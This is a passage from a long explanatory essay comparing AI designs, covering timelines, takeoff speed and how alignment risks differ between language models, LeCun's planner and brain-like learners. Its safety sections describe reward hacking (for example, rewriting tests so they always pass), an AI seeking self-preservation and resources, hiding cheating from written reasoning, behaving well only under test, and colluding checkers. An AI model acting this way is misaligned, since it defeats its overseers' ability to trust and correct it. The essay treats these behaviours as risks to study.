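| ARC-AGI-1 | Program search, 2020 | Reasoning models overtook it by 2024 | Partial, since the early leader was not a hybrid |
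| ARC-AGI-2 | Hybrid combined with a language-model solver, November 2025 | A language model scored higher a month later | Good, but on different puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No clear hybrid lead | Language models improved from under 1% | None |
| Chess | Search with hand-written evaluation | Search with a network took over and still leads | Poor |
| Robot planning | Hybrids, 2026 | Unknown | Too early |

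Chess may differ from the others partly because chess ratings have no maximum. An olympiad paper has a maximum of 42 points and ARC-AGI stops at 100%, so a hybrid cannot beat a network that gets everything right. When Leela's network improves, Leela can use the better network in its search, and so far it has always played better with search than the network does alone. A network could therefore match hybrids on every test with a maximum score while hybrids stayed ahead on open-ended problems.

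Networks also catch up partly by learning from hybrids. Both chess transformers trained on the output of programs that search, and developers use automated checkers to reward language models during training. If hybrids keep producing the training data for the networks that replace them, a hybrid that leads early on also helps developers build a better network.

Robot planning will test the pattern again. Networks would have caught up on this task too if a general model newer than π0 built the four-block tower more than 78% of the time, without a separate planner and without practising it.

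## How soon another design could arrive, and how fast each could improve

If general networks keep catching up with hybrids, a rival design has a chance only if it arrives before the networks reach superintelligence or if the networks stall. Researchers disagree about how likely either is, and about how quickly a new design would improve once it worked.

### What researchers expect

The AI research society AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. About a fifth were students, and two thirds worked mainly in universities. According to The Decoder, 76% of respondents rated "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI as "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

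The question's wording is broader and vaguer than The Decoder's headline, which presents the result as scepticism about language models. "Current AI approaches" may or may not include reinforcement learning, tools and search. Someone who thinks language models need only one addition, such as continual learning, could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI within five years. LeCun and Marcus could give the same answer for different reasons. The question also leaves out when AGI might arrive, what else might produce it, and whether the same methods could go on to produce superintelligence. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before language models reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad.

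AAAI also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8% of those who answered said at least 50%. This is limited evidence of support for hybrids, because only slightly over 55% of respondents chose to answer questions about reasoning, so the majority was about 160 people. It is also unclear what the percentage measures. AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine takes 64% of the running time but does 19% of the arithmetic, so the program could count as more or less than half symbolic depending on the measure.

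Answers to surveys that ask for dates depend even more on wording. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, down from 2060 a year earlier. Yet their median for the full automation of labour was 2116, although machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. A 2025 survey asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81%, and another quarter at 30%. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, if it survives review, came 14 years before 2040.

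Sarma and colleagues find it more useful to group forecasters by what they think AGI requires:

| View | What AGI requires | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Today's architecture with incremental improvements | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocates, nearer end | Continued scaling and some targeted new architectures | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm-shift advocates, sceptical end | A new paradigm, because deep learning hits fundamental limits | 2050s or later |
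| Economic sceptics | No shared view | 2040s or later, for economic transformation |

These positions are simplified, and some people's views combine parts of more than one. LeCun thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, but in October 2024 he said reaching it would take "several years if not a decade", with some chance that it would take much longer. His estimate overlaps with those of people who expect language models to succeed.

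### Extending the approach or replacing it

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up AGI systems, moving to a new AI paradigm, combining many agents into a collective, and using AI to improve AI. More than one could happen at once. All four begin after AGI exists, so even if a language model reaches AGI first, a different design could still replace it before superintelligence.

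A new design could extend the current paradigm, as continual learning would, or replace it, as Byrnes's cortex-like algorithm would. LeCun's JEPA is harder to classify because it uses transformers and gradient descent but changes what the network predicts. The distinction affects timing because an extension can reuse existing software, data centres and sometimes trained weights, while a replacement may not be able to use most of them.

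The route through collectives depends more on cheap computation than on a new design. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 after six years and under $1,000 after ten. A company could then run about a million times as many copies for the same money. That would speed up any work that divides into parts, but copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, so they might all overlook the same idea.

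### How long until the next breakthrough

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in his 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that needing a new paradigm would not guarantee that AGI is far off. He asks how far back in the history of AI the new design would branch off from language models. It might need a breakthrough as large as the transformer, which came in 2017, nine years before the essay, or one as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, 16 years before it.

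He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. The mathematics is simple. Suppose a paradigm is a years old and will last L years in total, and that today is a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed, a/L, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The wait for its successor exceeds t years only if L is greater than a + t, which means that the fraction is below a/(a + t). Therefore:

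P(wait longer than t) = a / (a + t)

For a = 9, the chance of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, or 50%. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance that the breakthrough comes within three years is 25%. Alexander gives these figures for the transformer and deep learning. The table adds the upper end of the range and a row for a design that would replace neural networks altogether.

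| Last comparable breakthrough | Age in years | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 25% chance of waiting more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Neural networks, 1950s | About 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 210 years |

Alexander points out that people who believe in language models also expect AGI in about three to five years. But he is comparing a one-in-four chance with the date they consider likely. His own 50% dates are 2035 and 2042, close to Sarma and colleagues' dates for the nearer group of paradigm-shift advocates.

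The estimate depends largely on which past advance one counts from. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022 and long reasoning in 2024. Counting from 2024 would give an even chance of another such advance within two years. Nobody knows which past advance the missing one will resemble, and the formula provides no way to tell.

The short-term figure would be almost the same without Lindy's law. If breakthroughs instead arrive at random, at a steady average rate of one every nine years, the chance of one within three years is 1 − e^(−3/9), or 28%. But the chance of waiting more than 27 years drops from 25% to 5%. Alexander thinks breakthroughs will come faster than even Lindy's law implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI systems will soon add to it. His list offers some support, since 43 years separate the multi-layer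 network of 1967 from modern deep learning, and only seven separate deep learning from the transformer.

A bigger weakness is that the next breakthrough may not be the one needed for AGI. If each breakthrough has only a 50% chance of being enough, useful ones arrive every 18 years on average, and the chance of one within three years falls to 15%. New methods also take time to put to use, and ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander replies that most of that time was spent building up scale, and that because companies have now done this, a new method could quickly receive enough compute. This argument is convincing for a method that runs well on current chips, but less so for one that needs years of data from robots or patients.

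Alexander also expects companies to have little reason to switch while language models keep improving. If progress stopped, he thinks they would spend a few months trying existing proposals, then continue scaling with whichever worked. This requires at least one of those proposals to work. There are many, including JEPA, but nobody has yet shown that any of them keeps improving where language models stop.

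### One sudden step or many visible ones

How fast a design goes from human level to superintelligence is a separate question from when it arrives. Bostrom expressed the speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if months to years, and slow if decades or longer.

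For language models, both parts of the ratio are large. Each advance takes more compute than the last, but companies keep spending more, and AI systems increasingly help with the research. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, *AI 2027* implies that getting from an AI that is clearly relevant to AGI to superintelligence would take millions of person-years of research, much of it done by AI systems. Weaker systems should appear first on this path, and many would become products. Sarma and colleagues describe a gradual version, in which AI speeds up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, over years. They also describe a view more pessimistic about progress, in which shortages of hardware, data or ideas delay superintelligence until a decade or more after research is fully automated.

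Byrnes expects his brain-like design to be easy to improve once it works at all. He guesses that going from the first clearly impressive results to superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most two calendar years. A single training run might even be enough. His forecast doesn't depend on AI systems improving themselves, although he thinks this could shorten the last part. He says the new paradigm will "probably" arrive five to 25 years after 2025, but admits that nobody knows.

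Byrnes's estimate of the hardware is just as extreme. He thinks a human-level system could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that language models needed in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. In practice, he expects researchers to use around ten of Nvidia's H100 chips. At roughly 10^15 operations a second each, ten chips running at full speed would finish the training in 23 days, a little longer than the couple of weeks he suggests.

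The argument for a short takeoff is that a brain-like system would learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, without a head start from imitating people, and whatever let it reach human level would carry it further. More neurons, higher speed and copying could then improve it again. Byrnes argues that takeoff would be slow only if some obstacle kept a system that already did impressive work below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he cannot see what that obstacle would be.

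Ryan Greenblatt expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone will get a much less efficient version working on a huge computing cluster and use it to automate large parts of AI research. He also points out that chess and Go programs took many years to improve from the level of weak human players to beyond that of the best.

Greenblatt's figures for Go show how much the speed of improvement depends on the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. He puts a skilled player two standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it, a gap of 5.5. AlphaZero gained perhaps two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase, so he estimates that it needed 30 to 300 times as much compute to cross the gap. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that takes 1.5 to 2.5 years. For AI systems about as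 good as the best humans, he expects a gain of only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held across the whole gap, crossing it would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or about 38,000, times as much compute, which would take 4.6 years to reach.

A design that first worked on a small computer could skip much of this wait, because large data centres already exist, whereas one that needed those data centres from the start would have to wait for more hardware or better algorithms. The speed of takeoff therefore depends heavily on how efficient the first working version is. AlexNet was a breakthrough on cheap hardware, but ChatGPT came only after another decade of scaling and invention, much longer than Byrnes's two years.

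Greenblatt also expects developers to combine a new method with language models, which would spread its effects over a longer period. Byrnes replies that imitation would hinder a brain-like learner. That may be true of the cortex, but other rival designs have combined easily with existing systems. Meta's researchers connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and Olmo Hybrid combines recurrent layers with attention. Such components would improve language models step by step, without another design suddenly taking the lead.

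### Whether today's systems could invent their successor

A language model might also find the new design itself. The limits of language models would then matter much less, provided the models became good enough at research before reaching those limits.

AI companies report that they have already automated a good deal of their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from people writing code, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents writing whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article about it, reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Claude Code's preview release, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Those figures come from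 ratings Anthropic made using its own models.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had achieved an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

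When coding gets faster, research as a whole speeds up much less. If programming takes 40% of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the work takes 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65 of the original time, so research goes only about 1.5 times as fast. Programmers can also misjudge how much AI tools help them. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, but the trial is a good reason to want measurements from outside the companies, which keep most of the relevant data private.

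Even fully automating AI research might not make progress accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI systems can drive by themselves, without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the self-improvement feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder.

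For example, suppose AI capability first doubles in 12 months. Each doubling makes research 50% faster, but the next doubling requires 30% more research. The second doubling then takes 12 × 1.3/1.5 = 10.4 months and the third takes 9.0, so progress accelerates. If each doubling instead requires 80% more research than the last, the second and third take 14.4 and 17.3 months, so progress slows even though AI speeds up research by the same amount. Rapid progress at one moment therefore does not prove that a self-sustaining acceleration is under way, and one can begin before anybody notices it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also finds that companies can jointly cross the threshold by sharing improvements, even if none would cross it alone.

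The difficulty of the remaining problems matters particularly for new designs. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot with a short arm can fill many baskets without ever reaching the top of the tree. Similarly, several researchers have noticed that agents contribute to advanced research but solve only the easier problems. The number of problems an agent has solved is therefore a poor guide to which ones it will solve next.

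Some critics of scaling doubt that language models can reach AGI or invent the architecture that could. Sarma and colleagues describe this view as a particularly strong form of doubt. On this view, neurosymbolic integration or a proper world model would require a conceptual leap that people would have to make. Byrnes similarly expects language models to remain research tools, like a programming library or a search engine.

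If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof survives review, AI agents have solved a problem that defeated mathematicians for decades, and inventing a new AI design may not require a bigger leap. The transformer, for example, relied on attention, which researchers had already used in recurrent networks. But a new architecture is harder to test than a proof, which a proof checker can confirm. It needs expensive experiments, and its advantages may appear only at large scale. Open-ended research also requires judgement, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test lacked.

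How well AI systems can search for a successor also depends on the kind of successor. A better arrangement of layers usually lowers the loss a little even in a small network, so an agent can test thousands of variations and build on the best. Byrnes expects his design to look unimpressive until it is nearly complete, so early tests would give an agent almost no guidance. Automated research is therefore more likely to produce a series of improved networks than to suddenly produce a copy of the cortex, unless AI systems also become good at choosing which ideas to pursue when early results look unpromising.

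## How the risks differ between designs

A design that took two years to get from human level to superintelligence would leave far less time for safety work than one that took decades. The designs also differ in how people could control them, whatever their speed. Researchers use the term alignment for the general problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

### Written goals and learned judgements

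No single part of a language model contains its goal. Developers write instructions in the prompt, but the trained weights determine how the model interprets them and whether it follows them. LeCun considers this a basic flaw. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which he calls for systems that are safe by design, unlike language models, which rely on fine-tuning for safety.

His own design is a planner that chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, divides the cost into two kinds. A task cost, T, measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail costs, G, penalise dangerous states along the way:

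total cost = T(s_n) + G(s_1) + G(s_2) + … + G(s_n)

Here s_1 to s_n are the states that the world model predicts after each action. For long plans, he wants several levels of planning, each with guardrails. In his example of a trip from New York to Paris, the high-level plan is to go to the airport, and a lower-level plan sets out how to get down to the street and find a taxi.

In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun says that a system with hard-wired objectives cannot, "by construction", produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He compares designing the guardrails to writing laws. His claim holds only if the guardrails reject a plan outright. If they only add to the plan's cost, as in the formula, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh them.

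Engineers can read an explicit objective and change it without retraining the whole network. But Byrnes argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to LeCun's 2022 paper, that it is hard to write an objective for things that no sensor measures. LeCun's design puts the system's basic drives in a module that learning cannot alter. Some of the drives, such as avoiding heat or a flat battery, need only a simple sensor. Others, such as enjoying human company and disliking human pain, would probably need a network trained on examples that people had labelled.

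Suppose a cleaning robot is built to minimize the mess left over plus 100 times the harm to people. A camera can measure the mess, but the estimate of harm comes from a network trained on videos of accidents. The videos included falls and collisions but no poisonous gas.

| Plan | Mess left | Real harm | Estimated harm | Real cost | Cost the planner calculates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mop with soap | 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 3 | 4 |
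| Mop with bleach and ammonia | 0 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 1 |

The planner chooses bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. It has followed its written objective exactly. A heavier penalty for harm would not change this choice, because the estimated harm is the same for both plans.

Searching through many plans turns rare errors into likely ones. If a network badly underestimated the harm of one plan in 1,000, a system that tried a single plan at random would run into the error 0.1% of the time. V-JEPA 2's planner samples 800 actions in each of ten rounds. If all 8,000 were independent, the chance that at least one contained the error would be 1 − 0.999^8,000, or 99.97%. The planner keeps whichever action scores best, so it could choose a harmful action that otherwise scored well.

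In Byrnes's examples, a robot whose goal is to be near happy people who praise it might keep them on a heroin drip, or it might edit a film until some odd texture caused its own scoring network to wrongly give a perfect score. A second learned component, the critic, estimates costs beyond the end of the plan and can fail in the same way.

LeCun would correct such errors through experience. In his slides, he recommends reinforcement learning only when a plan turns out differently from the prediction, to adjust the world model or the critic. He also told TIME that airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering, and that he expects the same of AI. The magazine's editors added that thousands of passengers died in the process. Trial and error works as long as people survive the errors and can undo them. Correction comes too late if a robot gasses its owner or an AI system copies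 itself to computers that nobody controls.

Language models have learned evaluators too, since developers often train a network to predict which answers people will like and then use it as the reward. When training optimizes too hard for this reward, the language model tends to produce nonsense, such as one word repeated endlessly. A planner with an accurate world model would instead find a plan that works. So the better the world model, the more dangerous a mistake in the evaluator becomes. LeCun's claim is convincing for limits on a gripper's force or a motor's temperature, which a sensor can measure and a few lines of code can enforce, but much weaker for a rule such as "do no harm".

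LeCun can reply that agents without a world model are more dangerous. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost none of today's agents can predict the results of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous". The Othello and New York taxi experiments suggest that networks trained on sequences do learn partial world models, but the taxi network's street map included streets that don't exist. An agent that relied on such a map could wrongly predict the results of its actions, which supports LeCun's point more than it refutes it.

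### What a proof can guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for stronger evidence of safety than tests can provide. According to the paper, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles. This is weak evidence, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of passing the test. The result may also stop holding if other drivers start behaving differently around such cars. An AI system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then.

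They propose to combine three components:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose a robot arm stops whenever someone comes too close to its reach. The specification is that the arm must never touch a person while it is moving. In the world model, people move at 2 metres a second at most, and the arm needs 0.4 seconds to detect someone and stop. A person can cover 0.8 metres in that time, so a verifier can prove that stopping at any greater distance is safe. But a child running at 5 metres a second covers 2 metres, so the arm may hit them even though the proof is valid, because the world model was wrong about how fast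 people move.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this problem and want world models to err on the side of caution. A speed limit of 12.5 metres a second, which is faster than any sprinter, would require a distance of 5 metres. That is safe, but the arm would stand idle for most of the day in a busy workshop. They also require the world model to include every effect that matters for the specification. Nobody knows how to write such a model for a superintelligence that talks to millions of people and runs companies.

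They draw encouragement from civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But bridge builders could rely on measurements of steel and stone, whose properties don't change in response to the bridge. There is no comparably accurate theory of how people react to a persuasive machine.

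The specification can also be wrong, and a proof checker can't detect that. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets an account fall below zero. An engineer writes the statement in Lean and represents the balance as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The theorem "the balance is never below zero" is then true of any program, including one that pays out £5 to a customer who has £3. Lean accepts the proof even though the software can lose the bank money. This is why volunteers who examined the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis also had to confirm that it proved the right statement.

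None of this requires an AI system without neural networks. A network can propose a plan and write the proof, and a much simpler checker can verify the proof, so nobody has to trust the network. General AI models have also become good enough at formal proof to change research plans. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple set up to develop tools of this kind. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use the tools and expand the tools instead, because general models had improved so fast.

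ARIA expects to apply them first to cybersecurity and microelectronics. Its revised plan also mentions balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. These are sensible choices, because engineers already have good models of circuits and power grids. But guarantees in these areas would be far from a guarantee for a general agent. Making proofs easier to produce leaves the other two components as the main obstacles, and both depend on people knowing what to write down.

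### What people can read

A symbolic program such as MYCIN can list every rule it applied, so a doctor can follow its reasoning. But readable steps are not enough if there are too many of them. For example, Lean can check all 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof, but no human is known to fully understand it.

Language models reason in words, which gives developers a chance to notice a bad plan before the model carries it out. In theory, the text should contain something useful, because a transformer generally has to write down intermediate results to get through a long serial calculation. But it doesn't have to write them in a form that people understand. GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games already contained a shorthand it had made up. And many bad decisions take only a few steps, so a model could make them without writing anything about them.

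Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that models' written reasoning often reveals misbehaviour, sometimes in plain words, but also leaves out things that influenced their answers. Training a model not to write about cheating can teach it to cheat without mentioning it, so developers who want to use the reasoning as a warning have a reason not to penalise models for what they write there.

A change of architecture could remove this source of information altogether. A network with recurrent layers is more efficient because it needs to write less, so companies would have to give up some performance to keep the reasoning in words.

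LeCun's planner works entirely with numbers, and the largest V-JEPA 2 encoder turns a 16-frame clip into about 2.9 million of them. But *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* argues that the planner would be much easier to interpret than other networks, because it plans explicitly and its world model only predicts. An engineer could look up which plans it considered and which term in the cost function decided between them. In a language model, the same weights contain both its knowledge and its tendencies to act.

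The engineer would still need to translate the predicted states into something a person can understand. The essay describes this as feasible, and researchers have already recovered board positions and the locations of cities from the internal numbers of other networks. But a JEPA learns to leave out details that it can't predict or doesn't need. If it leaves gas out of its representation of a kitchen, no tool can recover that information from the representation.

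### Imitation, reward and motives

Reading a system's plans matters less if it has no harmful goals. Byrnes thinks imitation is the main reason today's language models are fairly safe, though he also thinks it limits their abilities. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that when a model is trained to predict text, what it observes directly becomes what it does. If people usually answer a question kindly, the model learns to answer it kindly, without needing a reason to. In human writing, kindness is seldom part of a plan to betray someone, so a model that copies it will seldom betray anyone.

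A system that learns its behaviour from reward doesn't get this benefit. If it watches a man queue for ice cream, it learns what he wants and how he gets it, but it has no reason to join the queue unless it already likes ice cream. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to learn about kindness in the same way, as a fact about people that it can exploit, and to be kind only while that serves its purposes.

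He uses invented figures to show how much of a language model's ability comes from imitation. A network with random weights might produce a difficult proof with a probability of 10^−50. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and rewards from automatic checking to 30%. On these figures, pretraining supplies 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten, or 95% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. This is slightly less than the 99% he attributes to imitation.

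The small remainder may still strongly affect a model's motives. Rewarding behaviour that looks nice can't separate a model that means well from one that is waiting for an opportunity, because both look nice. Rewarding success on checkable tasks favours whatever works, including lying and cheating. Byrnes therefore expects language models to become less trustworthy as reinforcement learning shapes more of their behaviour. Later training stages have begun to use as much compute as pretraining. But Byrnes believes that most of the compute for automatically checked rewards goes into generating attempts and leads to relatively few changes in the weights, so compute alone does not show how much reinforcement learning now shapes behaviour.

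Someone also has to write the reward, and programs often find a way to earn it that the writer did not intend. One program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. A coding model that earns points for passing tests can replace the tests with code that always reports success. If people punish every misdeed they notice, a program that misbehaves without getting caught can earn as much reward as one that behaves well.

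Imitation is a less dependable source of good motives than this contrast suggests. People also write threats, lies and stories about murderous robots, and Byrnes mentions the death threats from an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Reward can also produce kindness, since on his account the human brain learns its behaviour through reward, and most people care about others. He accepts this, and guesses that the genome specifies the necessary drives in the equivalent of dozens or hundreds of lines of code. His research aims to work out that code. If he succeeded, programmers could give a brain-like AI the same drives directly.

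Whole brain emulation would avoid the search by copying a person's motives along with the rest of the brain. That is reassuring only if the copy is accurate, the person is trustworthy and nobody edits the result.

LeCun doubts that intelligence brings any desire for power. He told TIME that the wish to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies, and that orangutans are smart but have no such wish. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with James Manyika (2026), he says that people will remain the "boss" of AI systems smarter than they are, much as a professor directs a gifted student.

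Byrnes answers that an AI could seek power without wanting to dominate. An AI that wants to design a better solar cell can't do so if someone switches it off, and it can do so faster with more money and computers. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and gain resources, a tendency that researchers call instrumental convergence. The strength of this tendency depends on what else the system wants. Someone who wants to be a good friend cares about how they act as well as the outcome, and Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could have such preferences too. That makes him more hopeful than some other researchers who expect disaster by default, but nobody has shown how to train these preferences into a powerful planner.

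The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio would rather build a system with no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with several colleagues, calls it "Scientist AI". It would explain observations and answer questions without acting in the world. Researchers could use it to speed up science, including safety research, and as a guardrail on AI agents that other people build.

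Such a guardrail might estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause serious harm and block the action if that probability is too high. The limit would have to be very low. If it were 0.1%, and an agent took 1,000 actions that each carried that risk, the chance of at least one serious harm would be 63%. The estimates would also have to withstand an agent that searches for actions the guardrail misjudges, the same problem as with the cleaning robot.

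It would also be easy to turn a Scientist AI into an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action, report the result and repeat. The design therefore protects people from goals that emerge during training, but not from a company that adds a goal because agents sell better. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that Bengio's new research has changed his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". The change is notable because Bengio has long been one of the most worried researchers in the field, but he is judging his own unfinished work.

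### Separate services or one agent

The engineer K. Eric Drexler wants to limit what each system does, whatever its goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that superhuman ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, and that no single agent would need long-term goals. To develop a vaccine, for example, one service might propose molecules, another predict their side effects and a third look for flaws in the trial design, while people decide what to do next. Services could also develop new services, so even AI research could be automated without a single agent in charge.

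Some current programs that call a network, such as AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve, resemble this because they do one kind of job and stop. But companies have built general models that do many kinds of work, and increasingly let them run for hours or days at a time. A single agent has an advantage in work where each decision depends on many earlier ones, such as running a business, because it doesn't have to pass along all the context to another service at each step. Services that keep passing work to each other to meet a distant target may also behave much like an agent, even if none of them does so alone.

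Separate services make a system safer mainly if they fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two independent components each fail with probability 1/n, both fail with probability 1/n². If three independent checkers each miss 10% of dangerous plans, only 0.1% of those plans would get past all three. But if the checkers run on the same language model and share its blind spots, they could all miss the same 10%. The checkers might also cooperate with the system they are supposed to check. METR's August 2026 report covers an attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The report is evidence that many copies of a model with tools can behave in ways that tests of one copy miss.

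### Which safety research would carry over

Most practical safety research now concerns language models, so part of it could become useless if another design replaces them. How large a part depends on the design. The table gives a rough judgement for three possible successors.

| Safety method | Language model with far more reinforcement learning | LeCun's planner | Brain-like learner |
|---|---|---|---|
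| Reading written reasoning | Yes, while it reasons in text | No | Probably not |
| Training on examples of good behaviour | Less than now | Only for its learned costs | Little, in Byrnes's view |
| Studying a network's internal numbers | Yes | The methods, but not the findings | Perhaps the methods |
| Testing before release | Yes | Yes, if it then stops learning | Its results would soon go out of date |
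| Checking actions before they happen | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the checker can keep up |
| Restricting access to networks, money and laboratories | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Continual learning makes any design harder to test. A language model with fixed weights stays the same after release, apart from what its harness adds. But Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to keep changing as it has new ideas, so it might lose any good intentions it had when it was tested.

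Many developers hope to use trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones. *Foom & Doom 2* gives several reasons why this might fail with a new design. There may be no trustworthy version to start with, and learning the stronger system's new ideas may change the supervisor's motives. The supervisor may also lack the knowledge it needs. If an AI has spent six months planning a company, a supervisor that spot-checks one decision in 1,000 can't judge that decision without learning most of what the AI has learned. Human auditors face the same difficulty and still catch some fraud because they can demand records and explanations, but this works only if the records are honest.

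These problems would be smaller if the new design arrived as an addition to language models, as Greenblatt expects. Developers could then keep the parts they understand and study one new component at a time. If a brain-like AI appeared separately and became superintelligent within two years, as Byrnes expects, developers would have little time to adapt old methods or invent new ones.

LeCun and Byrnes also disagree about when safety work should start. LeCun told TIME that engineers haven't begun to solve the problem because nobody has a good design for a superintelligence yet. Byrnes compares this to planning to breed a new intelligent species and leaving until later the question of whether it will care about people. He thinks researchers already know enough about brain-like designs to start working out what reward those designs should have. Some of the work can start before this disagreement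 is settled, because any planner needs an evaluator that can withstand a search for its mistakes, and any powerful agent needs limits on what it can reach.
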